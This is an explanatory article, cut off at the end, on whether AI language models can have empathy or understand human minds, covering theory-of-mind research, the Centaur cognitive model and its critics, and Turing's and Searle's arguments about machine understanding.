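# Whether AI systems can have empathy and understand human minds, and the argument that we do not know enough about how humans think

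## What empathy and understanding mean, and the argument in steps

Empathy is the usual name for a group of capacities by which people know what others think and feel, share those feelings, and care how others fare. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*; before that, people mostly spoke of sympathy. AI systems now reply to people in distress, often in warm and fitting words, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems have any of these capacities or only imitate them. One argument holds that nobody knows enough about how humans think to build a machine that thinks as they do, or to say that an existing machine understands or empathises.

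### The parts of empathy

Suppose a woman tells a friend that her father has died. From this and what he knows of her, the friend can work out that she is grieving, that she may also be relieved because her father was ill for years, and that she does not want to talk about the will. Working out what another person thinks or feels is cognitive empathy. The friend may also become sad himself, which is affective empathy if his feeling is a response to hers and matches it. He may also want to help her, perhaps by cooking a meal or driving her to the funeral. Being moved to help another person is empathic concern, which psychologists also call motivational empathy or compassion.

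These usually occur together, which is presumably why one word covers them, but they can occur separately. Weisz and Cikara, in *Strategic Regulation of Empathy*, describe a parent whose daughter has had a fight with a friend. The parent understands the girl's distress, shares it and wants to cheer her up. When the same girl is upset because she can't have a second bowl of ice cream, the parent still understands and wants to cheer her up, but shares much less of her distress. Weisz and Cikara also report an experiment on a simulated sale in which the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum. Taking the other side's perspective helped people find and claim value in the deal, while empathic concern made them do worse.

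Affective empathy also differs from emotional contagion and personal distress. In emotional contagion, a person catches a feeling but need not be aware that it came from someone else, as when someone in a panicking crowd starts to panic or a newborn cries when another newborn cries. In personal distress, a friend's grief makes the listener feel bad, but his attention is on his own discomfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funeral, where a guest may catch the sadness in the room, imagine how the family feels, sympathise with them, and at the same time resent having to be there on a busy day.

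Empathic concern, by contrast, does not require feeling what the other person feels. A detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to trigger it. Whether a being with no feelings could have it depends on the definition. Weisz and Cikara define it as a desire to promote others' well-being, while philosophers often define it as a distinct emotion, sorrow *for* the other person.

"Cognitive empathy" is also a slightly awkward term, because many people take "empathy" to imply some kind of knowledge from the inside. In the wide sense that researchers often use, someone who knows from a textbook what depression does to people, and infers that a newly diagnosed acquaintance is sad, has cognitive empathy. Researchers can test a machine for cognitive empathy in this sense because it doesn't depend on how the knowledge was acquired.

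Perceived empathy is a separate concept, meaning how empathic a message seems to the person who receives or rates it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, measured it by asking people to rate relationship advice written by humans and by an AI model. For cognitive empathy, raters were asked whether they agreed that "the author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee". The items for the emotional and motivational parts also used the word "seems". Such ratings measure an impression, which a text can give regardless of what went on inside its author.

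### Theory of mind and felt experience

Cognitive empathy draws on a more general ability called theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) defined the term in a study of chimpanzees. They called the ability a theory because beliefs and wishes cannot be observed directly, and because attributing them makes predictions possible. They showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a man struggling to get at bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought that she had grasped what the man wanted and knew, but they admitted that the experiment could not rule out that she had simply chosen what she would do in his place. They called this second explanation "empathy", using the word in a narrower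 sense than today's. To tell the two explanations apart, they proposed testing whether her choices depended on who the actor was. If they did not, she was consulting only herself.

The best-known test for people, the Sally–Anne test, is about false beliefs. As *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) describes it, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. Answering "in the basket" requires distinguishing what Sally believes from what is true, but it doesn't require feeling anything.

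Felt experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like to be in a mental state. A dentist may know which nerve is causing a patient's toothache and predict when the patient will wince, but only the patient feels the pain.

Researchers do not agree on whether empathy requires felt experience. Schaich Borg and Read quote a strict definition by the philosopher Joel Smith, on which A empathises with B if and only if A is consciously aware that B is in a certain state, is consciously aware of what that state feels like, and on this basis is consciously aware of how B feels. By that standard, a listener who correctly infers a friend's grief but does not know what grief feels like does not empathise. Other definitions in their survey allow empathy, or some of its components, to be unconscious.

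### Two accounts of understanding

On the behavioural account, a system understands if it responds as something that understands would. Suppose the friend mentions that she keeps picking up the phone to ring her father, and later that her brother hasn't called. If the replies continue to fit whatever she brings up, then on this account the system understands. The account is related to logical behaviourism, a view about what mental words mean. *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of "Henry has a toothache", which for a logical behaviourist means roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. The standard objection is that behaviour and mental state can each occur without the other, since a good actor can produce pain behaviour without pain, and a determined person can hide agony.

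The functional account defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its links to other states, whatever it is made of. In a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish for it to stop, anxiety and, unless some stronger wish intervenes, wincing or moaning. On this account, anything with a state in that role is in pain, including a Martian made of silicon. The actor is not in pain, because he winces without having such a state. In the example of the friend's news, fitting replies are therefore not enough. They have to come from a state that her news caused, that shapes what the system takes her to need, and that would have led to quite different words if her father had only missed a train.

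In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a computer's answers could make an interrogator take it for a human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Turing among the forerunners of the functional account, even though his proposal looks like the behavioural account in its purest form. It does so because he identified thoughts with inner states that have a certain role in producing further states and verbal answers. Philosophers still disagree about whether either account leaves out felt experience.

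### How developers make a language model

The AI systems in most of this dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to continue text. They feed it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forums, as Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* describes, and training adjusts the numbers to improve the model's guesses at the next token. Then they train it to act as an assistant, using feedback from people and from other AI systems. *Grown from us*, an essay that grew out of conversations at the AI company Anthropic, says that the model first learns the whole range of human voices in the text, and that the later training selects a region within that range. More recently, developers have also made large gains, especially in mathematics, coding and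 science, by having systems generate intermediate steps before they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody writes the model rules about people at any stage, such as "someone whose father has died is probably sad". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models learn their own strategies from the data, and that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. Developers do write rules of conduct, such as Anthropic's constitution, which Wikipedia describes as a set of rules for the desired behaviour of the system, but these rules do not explain how human emotions such as grief work.

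### The missing-account argument

Call the inference from "we lack a sufficient account of how humans think" to a conclusion about what AI can be or do the missing-account argument. People tend to state it in a single breath, and it then covers two arguments that have little in common beyond their opening line. On the building reading, we cannot make what we cannot explain:

1. Nobody has a sufficient account of how humans think, including how they understand and feel for one another.
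2. To build a machine that can do something, its makers must be able to explain how to do it.
3. Therefore nobody can at present build a machine that thinks, understands and empathises as humans do.

Peter Denning, a computer scientist, makes a version of this argument in his book *Turing's Mistake*. He bases it on tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but cannot put into words. In the standard example, from Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962), a person can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how he keeps his balance. Denning's own example is a virtuoso violinist who cannot describe to a pupil how to produce the music. The publisher's summary, Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, gives the steps of the argument. A computer needs encoded data and instructions, tacit knowledge resists encoding, and how people hold such knowledge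 is "largely a mystery", so nobody can begin to communicate it to a machine. Denning counts feelings and everyday dealings with other people as tacit knowledge, so his argument applies to empathy.

Denning cites as evidence Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt, begun in the 1980s, to record common sense in a database. After 40 years it held 25 million entries, but Denning judges that they still did not provide the background an expert needs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had relied on a similar premise. According to Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, Dreyfus held that computers require explicit instructions and that human skill does not break down into such instructions.

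How long the conclusion holds depends on why we lack an account of how humans think. If science has not produced one yet, the barrier stands until it does, and anyone who concludes that human-level AI is not near also has to argue that the account will not arrive soon. Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* seems compatible with this milder version. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, Larson writes that we need to "better appreciate" our own intelligence to understand the real prospects of human-level AI. Denning's claim is stronger because, if tacit knowledge resists encoding by its nature, the barrier will not go away with time.

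"As humans do" also means something different from "human-level". Human-level AI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and only some definitions also require it to think as people do. Under the other definitions, the building reading needs the further premise that only the human way of thinking can produce the same performance.

On the recognising reading, the trouble lies with what anyone is entitled to say about a machine, however it came about:

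1. Nobody knows what empathy consists of.
2. To be justified in saying that a machine has a capacity, one must know what the capacity consists of.
3. Therefore nobody is justified in saying that a machine has empathy.

Disagreement over how to define empathy gives this reading some initial support. Cuff and colleagues reviewed forty-three definitions in *Empathy: A Review of the Concept* and found eight themes, including whether the two people's feelings must match and whether empathy has to show in behaviour. Schaich Borg and Read observe that researchers often hold strong and conflicting views about the right definition, and sometimes respond to work on empathic AI with some version of "well, that's not real empathy". They advise asking which abilities a given use requires instead of searching for the true definition. A system that answers medical questions has to keep patients willing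 to listen and to ask again, while one that provides long-term care may have to make them feel truly cared for.

"Nobody knows what empathy consists of" can mean that researchers use one word for several capacities, a problem they could fix by saying which one they mean. It can also mean that even after they pick one, such as feeling a sadness that matches a friend's, nobody knows what in a brain or a machine would amount to it. The recognising reading is much harder to refute if the second meaning is intended.

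The two readings also require different kinds of account. According to the building reading, a builder needs something like a recipe. An observer needs a criterion. A jury at a music competition has a criterion for good violin playing, though perhaps no member could explain how to play well.

The two readings also lead to different conclusions. If the building reading is sound, no machine with human-like empathy exists today. The recognising reading allows that one may already exist, and its premises count equally against confidently denying and confidently claiming that a machine has empathy. A person can also accept either reading without the other. Someone who thinks training can produce capacities nobody designed will reject the building reading, but may find empathy even harder to recognise in a machine whose makers cannot explain it. Someone who defends the behavioural account will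 reject the recognising reading, because they think fitting responses are enough for empathy, but may still doubt that anyone could get a machine to give such responses without first explaining how people do it.

Evidence for or against one of these claims may not apply to another. For example, an AI system's high score on a false-belief test is not evidence that it feels sad.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
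|---|---|
| Research on how people understand one another | How much of the account of human thinking is actually missing? |
| Philosophical argument | What would count as understanding or empathy, and could a machine have it in principle? |
| Things people made before they could explain them | Must builders be able to explain what they build? |
| A claimed mathematical proof | Can a machine learn to be human-like from data at all? |
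| Tests of language models | Can a model work out what people think and feel? |
| Measurements inside models | Does a model have inner states that play the role of emotions? |
| Studies of people who read or receive AI replies | How empathic do the replies seem? |
| Forecasts | When do informed people expect human-level AI? |

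## What is known about how people understand one another

The missing-account argument starts from the claim that nobody has a sufficient account of how humans think. Psychologists have studied how people understand one another for more than forty years and have learned a fair amount, so whether the claim is true depends on what the account has to be sufficient for. It might need to be good enough to predict what people will do, to explain why they do it, or to build something that does the same. An account can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Sailors had usable tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides, and astronomers can explain how the moon moves without being able to make one.

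### The false-belief task

Some of the firmest findings concern false beliefs. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original false-belief task in 1983, two years before other psychologists simplified it into the Sally–Anne story. A child watches a story acted out with dolls, in which a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a different cupboard. When Maxi comes back for it, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look.

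After the mother moves the chocolate, Maxi believes it is in one cupboard when it is in another. A child who answers from her own knowledge will point to where the chocolate is, which is the wrong answer. If the chocolate had not been moved, even a child with no notion of belief could have answered correctly that way.

None of the three- to four-year-olds in Wimmer and Perner's experiment got two such stories right, compared with 57% of children between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. Henry Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies in 2001 and found that the change came somewhat earlier, with children right half the time at about three years and eight months. Younger children did worse than chance because they pointed to where the object really was instead of guessing. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) also dates the appearance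 of theory of mind to around three or four. Researchers now give versions of the task to language models too.

A child could understand false beliefs and still fail a test of them, for instance because she misunderstands the question or can't resist pointing to where the object really is. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon avoided these problems with a test that required no answer. They showed 15-month-olds an actor with a true or false belief about where a toy was, and timed how long the infants looked when the actor reached for it. The infants looked longer when her reach did not match her belief, which Onishi and Baillargeon took as a sign of surprise. Other teams reported that toddlers looked to where a mistaken person was about to search.

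Several attempts to repeat the infant and toddler findings then failed. Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) re-ran four of the looking-ahead tasks with the original materials and procedures. Only one gave the original result reliably, and that result disappeared once they removed confounds from the task. Scores on the four tasks also did not correlate, though they should if all four measure the same ability. The evidence that infants grasp belief is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2010, although these failures don't prove that infants lack that grasp. The evidence for the change at around four still stands.

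### Learned theory or simulation

Theory-theory and simulation are two accounts of how children pass the task, and knowing when they pass it does not settle which is right. According to theory-theory, the child has learned something like a theory of minds, including the generalisation that people look for things where they last saw them, and she infers from it where Maxi will go. Cuzzolin describes the child on this account as a small scientist who forms hypotheses about people and checks them against experience. On the simulation account, she imagines being Maxi, with his wants and beliefs, and uses her own mind to work out where she would look, so she does not need the generalisation.

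The long run of wrong answers before the age of four fits theory-theory well, since it resembles the replacement of a bad theory by a better one. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal (1995) found that deaf children of hearing parents pass false-belief tasks late, which also fits, since these children often grow up with little conversation about thoughts and feelings. Adults also mispredict one another in ways that seem to come from a mistaken theory. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999) found that married people expected their spouses to claim too much credit for good deeds and too little blame for bad ones. The spouses actually overstated their share of both, as people would have predicted if they had consulted their own habits.

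The evidence for simulation comes largely from cases where people's own knowledge or feelings affect how they judge others. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) gave adults a harder version of the Maxi story and found that those who knew where the object had gone thought the mistaken character was more likely to look there. We would expect this if they were using their own minds as the model and had not fully set aside what they knew. Andrew Calder and colleagues (2000) described a patient with damage to the insula and nearby regions who was poor at recognising disgust in others and also felt less disgust himself. If he had relied only on theoretical knowledge to recognise disgust, he should still have been able to do so after his own feeling of it weakened.

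A single theory of belief and desire can cover everybody, which weakens Cuzzolin's objection that theory-theory would wastefully require people to store a very large number of theories about others. He also describes a third family of accounts, in which the brain has a module specialised for theory of mind, perhaps a product of evolution. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave this idea its best-known support in 1985, when 80% of the autistic children they tested failed the Sally–Anne task and most children with Down's syndrome passed it. According to Cuzzolin, the evidence for both theory and simulation is good enough that several authors want to stop choosing between them. People probably use both, but nobody has a worked-out account of when they use each.

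### Mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma discovered cells in the motor areas of macaque monkeys that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. For a while, these mirror neurons seemed to be the mechanism behind simulation. Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman proposed in 1998 that they might be part of how people simulate other minds, or a forerunner of that ability. Popular accounts went further and credited them with producing empathy.

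Claims about mirror neurons have since become more modest. Cuzzolin reports that interest in them has declined over the past 10 to 15 years, though research on their origin has confirmed that they matter for learning to associate sights with movements. Brain-stimulation studies suggest that mirror-neuron areas in people help with low-level processing, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not with interpreting what an action is for. Imaging studies find activity in these areas when people respond empathically to emotional faces, but this does not prove that the empathic response depends on that activity.

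### Cognitive and affective empathy in the brain

Studies of brain damage give better evidence on that point, because they can show which abilities a person loses when a particular region is damaged. Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues (2009) compared patients with damage in two parts of the frontal lobes. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, did badly on measures of cognitive empathy, but their emotional empathy was largely intact. Patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, on the side, had the opposite pattern. Finding both patterns makes it unlikely that one ability was impaired simply because it is more difficult than the other. However, the groups were small, and the researchers measured emotional empathy partly by questionnaire.

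Brain imaging also suggests that sharing people's feelings and working out their mental states are partly separate abilities. Tania Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned women while either they or their partners received a painful shock. The anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex, which are involved in the unpleasantness of pain, responded in both cases. Regions that register the location and intensity of pain responded only when the women themselves were shocked. Tasks about beliefs tend to engage other regions, chiefly the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction. However, Cuzzolin notes that the activity varies and that researchers still debate whether any brain structure is specialised for theory of mind. Since a person can lose much of one kind of empathy and keep the other, being good at working out what others feel is weak evidence of sharing those feelings,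 even in humans.

### Centaur, a model that predicts people

All this research studies one ability at a time. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many at once by training a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They regard such a model as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, a single theory of learning, memory, decision-making and other mental abilities.

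Binz and colleagues began by rewriting 160 published experiments as text. Each transcript contains the instructions and then, trial by trial, everything one participant saw and chose. The collection, Psych-101, holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had released openly, and trained it further on the transcripts. They left its original parameters fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only errors in predicting the participants' responses counted in the training, so the model was not trained to write instructions. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor, and they called the result Centaur.

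For the main test, the researchers held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur received a participant's session up to a given trial and assigned a probability to each possible next choice. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the person's actual choice a higher probability. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of existing cognitive models, each designed for particular kinds of task. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

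That comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone because they wanted to predict the behaviour of people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data (lower scores are better). One replaced a familiar story about spaceships looking for treasure with a story about magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the cognitive model. Another added a third option to a gambling task that had only two in the training data. Centaur scored 0.42, while the cognitive model scored 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on logical reasoning, which they had deliberately kept out of the training data. It scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92, but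 they had no cognitive model to compare it with.

One test comes close to measuring mind-reading. In the original study, participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent with matching statistics, and they did better with people. Centaur did too, with 64% accuracy for human moves and 35% for artificial ones. But most of Psych-101 is about learning and decision-making, and predicting slot-machine choices well is weak evidence that a model can tell what a grieving friend wants to hear. Binz and colleagues hope to add other areas, including social psychology. They also acknowledge that the participants come disproportionately from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

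### Whether prediction amounts to explanation

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well on its own tests but dispute what follows from that. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that predicting behaviour successfully does not imply explaining it, and that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind. They got it to recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and to give reaction times of one millisecond, according to a Science news story reprinted by Kritik Bakis as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Bowers compares Centaur and a person to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time while working quite differently inside.

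In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) take the argument about explanation further. Any serious theory of memory rules out certain patterns, such as memories becoming more available as time passes, or people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. They argue that Centaur could have learned either pattern if the data had contained it. They also ask what anyone would have learned if Centaur had predicted badly, since the fault might have been in the training data, the training method, the architecture or any of 70 billion parameters, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind. They conclude that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

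Other critics tested whether Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which it did best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When they deleted everything except the participant's past choices, it beat the models on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J", Centaur still predicted the human choices and again beat the models on all four. They infer that it relies on statistical cues in the sequence of responses and does not truly understand the instructions.

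The deletions support that inference better than the false instruction to always press J does. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the transcript still showed a participant who was clearly not pressing J every time. A person asked to guess that participant's next move would also have ignored the instruction. Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions than in any altered condition, so it makes some use of them. Liu and Ding say that their result does not invalidate the general approach.

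Centaur has a more serious problem when it must make choices without a record of a person's earlier ones. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until they swap halfway through. A model that always predicts "same choice as last time" will be right about most of a person's choices, because people mostly stay with a machine that pays. But if the same model plays by itself, it may stay with the wrong machine forever. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. However, they compared its play with that of a simple learning model, not with human data.

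They did use human data for a gambling task in which players have either one or six free choices left. People explore more when they have more choices left in which to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, playing by itself, failed to reproduce this effect, whereas Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration and winnings on the same kind of task. Some of this conflict may arise because Binz and colleagues measured total reward and exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured the share of optimal choices at each stage. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, where the player must notice that an unstated rule has changed, Centaur made substantially more errors than people do and did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and play.

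Binz has conceded part of the case about explanation. He agreed in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and said he hoped it could serve as a benchmark for new theories. In the same article, Olivia Guest called prediction "a red herring". She and Iris van Rooij have since argued that neither psychology nor AI is on especially solid ground. Live Science asked the Centaur authors about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication.

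Their more substantial answer is that a model nobody understands can help people find a theory they do understand. In an example from the Nature paper, participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, propose an explanation, which was that people count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, far worse than Centaur's 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies, which can be described in one sentence and scored 71.7, as good as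 Centaur.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, automated the procedure. The team includes several of the researchers who developed Centaur, as well as Younes Strittmatter, who had worked on the critical study by Namazova and colleagues. They had AI agents invent theories of how people choose between products, design experiments to tell the theories apart, run the experiments on Centaur and rewrite whichever theory did worse. Two theories remained after 25 rounds. According to the better one, people compare products one feature at a time, in order of reliability. They stop if the difference on one feature is large enough relative to the others, and otherwise use a weighted sum of all the features.

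Jagadish and colleagues then checked the theories against ten experiments with real people. The better theory predicted how often people chose each product with a mean squared error of 0.021. Two classic rules, choosing by the most reliable feature on which the products differ and choosing the product that wins on more features, had errors of 0.110 and 0.161. Theories found by running the same procedure on people reached 0.018, but they were derived from these same ten experiments. So despite its flaws, Centaur helped find a theory that holds for humans. This result comes from one run and one type of task, close to Centaur's training data, and Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants for experiments further from that data.

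### Enough to predict, to explain or to build

Scientists understand some narrow kinds of behaviour well enough to predict them. A psychologist can confidently predict that most three-year-olds given the false-belief task will say Maxi will look in the wrong cupboard, and Centaur or a good specialised model can predict choices in many laboratory tasks well above chance. Nobody has shown comparable accuracy for the open-ended situations in which people usually need empathy.

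Researchers know more about how people understand one another than "nobody knows how humans think" suggests, but their explanations have gaps. They can explain why a false belief is a harder test than a true one, and why a person with one kind of brain damage may understand a friend's grief without sharing it. They also have explicit theories of how people weigh up products. They cannot yet explain how theory and simulation combine in an ordinary conversation, or how networks of neurons represent the fact that Maxi is wrong.

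Building is the standard that present science clearly does not meet. Cuzzolin, who wants to build a machine theory of mind, judges that neuroscience cannot yet strongly inform its design. Centaur's makers adjusted a language model until its predictions fitted people's decisions, rather than implementing an account of how people decide. The first premise of the building reading is therefore true if "sufficient" means enough to serve as a recipe. The argument then depends on its second premise, that builders need a recipe.

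Recognising empathy in an AI system requires a criterion for empathy, but not knowledge of how to produce it. Whether we know enough to set that criterion depends on the kind of empathy. The false-belief task provides part of a criterion for cognitive empathy, because it specifies what someone must keep track of to answer correctly. For affective empathy, researchers rely on people's reports of their feelings and on activity in brain regions such as the insula. Neither measure can be applied to a language model without further argument, because the model has no insula and has learned from text in which people describe their feelings.

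## Philosophical arguments about machine understanding

Philosophers have argued about what would justify calling a machine a thinker for about as long as electronic computers have existed. In a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson complained that when people say wireless valves think, "we may despair of language", according to the introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by stringing symbols together at random, and know that it had written it. He thought no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused or be warmed by flattery.

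### Turing's answer to Jefferson

Turing (1950) replied to Jefferson that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Everyone would then be entitled to believe that only they think. Instead of arguing about this, people keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing expected Jefferson to extend the convention to a machine whose behaviour justified it.

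To be credited with understanding, the machine would have to pass an oral examination like those teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, the examiner says, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the machine replies that people who speak of a winter's day mean a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance".

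Turing's reply works well against someone who demands certainty, but less well against someone who only wants good evidence, because our evidence about other people goes beyond their conversation. They have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so we can reasonably suppose that they also feel as we do. This reasoning doesn't apply to a machine. Turing also left Jefferson's point about grief largely unanswered. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, and said only that nobody needs to solve the mystery before finding out whether a machine can pass the test.

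For half a century, no machine could take Turing's examination. As late as 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the best-known argument against machine understanding, the Chinese Room, partly because it assumed a program so far beyond existing technology that it was science fiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Language models can now discuss the wording of a poem they have just written, so the argument applies to machines that people use.

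### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a machine could pass a test of understanding without understanding anything. He was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but readers can infer that he didn't. Schank's kind of program could also infer this, using stored information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

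Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch and a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. He does not know that the first batch contains background information about restaurants, the second is a story about a hamburger, the third is a list of questions, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not know what the story is about.

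The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle argues that the rules deal only with the shapes of symbols, and that nobody can learn what the symbols stand for just by sorting them by shape. He calls what is missing intentionality, the feature of beliefs and wishes that makes them about something.

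Searle's argument differs from the recognising reading of the missing-account argument because he does not need to know what understanding consists of. He needs only one clear case in which it is absent, and he offers his own ignorance of Chinese. He also does not predict that machines will perform badly, since the answers from his room are perfect. Even if he is right, his argument gives no reason to think that AI with human-level performance is far away.

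### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man in the room doesn't. The system includes the man, the rules, the stock of symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but Searle argues that he still wouldn't understand Chinese, and so neither would any part of him.

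That last step is doubtful. Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that Searle chose an unusually limited conversation. If people outside asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies would not describe Searle or draw on his beliefs and memories. So if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than Searle, and his failure to notice it is not evidence that it is absent.

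This exchange weakens the second step of the argument as a proof, because something else in the room might understand even if the man does not. But Copeland and Cole have not shown that anything in the room does understand. Searle complains that his opponents simply insist that something must because the answers are good, when the dispute is about whether good answers are evidence of understanding.

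Defenders of the robot reply agree with Searle that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese, but they think this is because the room has no contact with the things its symbols refer to. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one. Defenders therefore propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it can connect the word with the thing. Searle answers that the camera would only supply more symbols. If some of the symbols entering his room came from a television camera, and some of those he sent out moved a robot's arms, he would have more work to do but would understand no more than before.

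The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head is the wrong sort of link between the robot and the world, and that other links might do better, though he admitted that nobody knew which. Even so, anyone who relies on the robot reply has given up strong AI as Searle defined it, because they require more than a program. The dispute also applies to current systems. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that many of the most powerful language models can process images and sound, which they first convert into tokens. Searle would regard these tokens as more symbols, but a defender of the robot reply might see them as a start toward linking the model to the world.

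In the brain-simulator reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, the program copies the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Defenders of the reply argue that if we deny that this machine understands Chinese, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle responds by replacing the neurons with water pipes. The man in the room looks up which valves to open, each connection between pipes stands for a synapse, and the right answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to produce understanding, which he regards as a biological process like photosynthesis.

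In the original Chinese room, Searle could report that he did not understand. Nobody can report from inside the pipes, so here he relies on the intuition that waterworks don't think. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare this to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. Searle accepts that other materials might do what brains do, and says that a machine can certainly think, since we are such machines. But this half of his position does depend on knowing which of the brain's powers matter. Nobody knows that, so he has no way to tell whether a given computer has them.

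### The octopus that learns from messages

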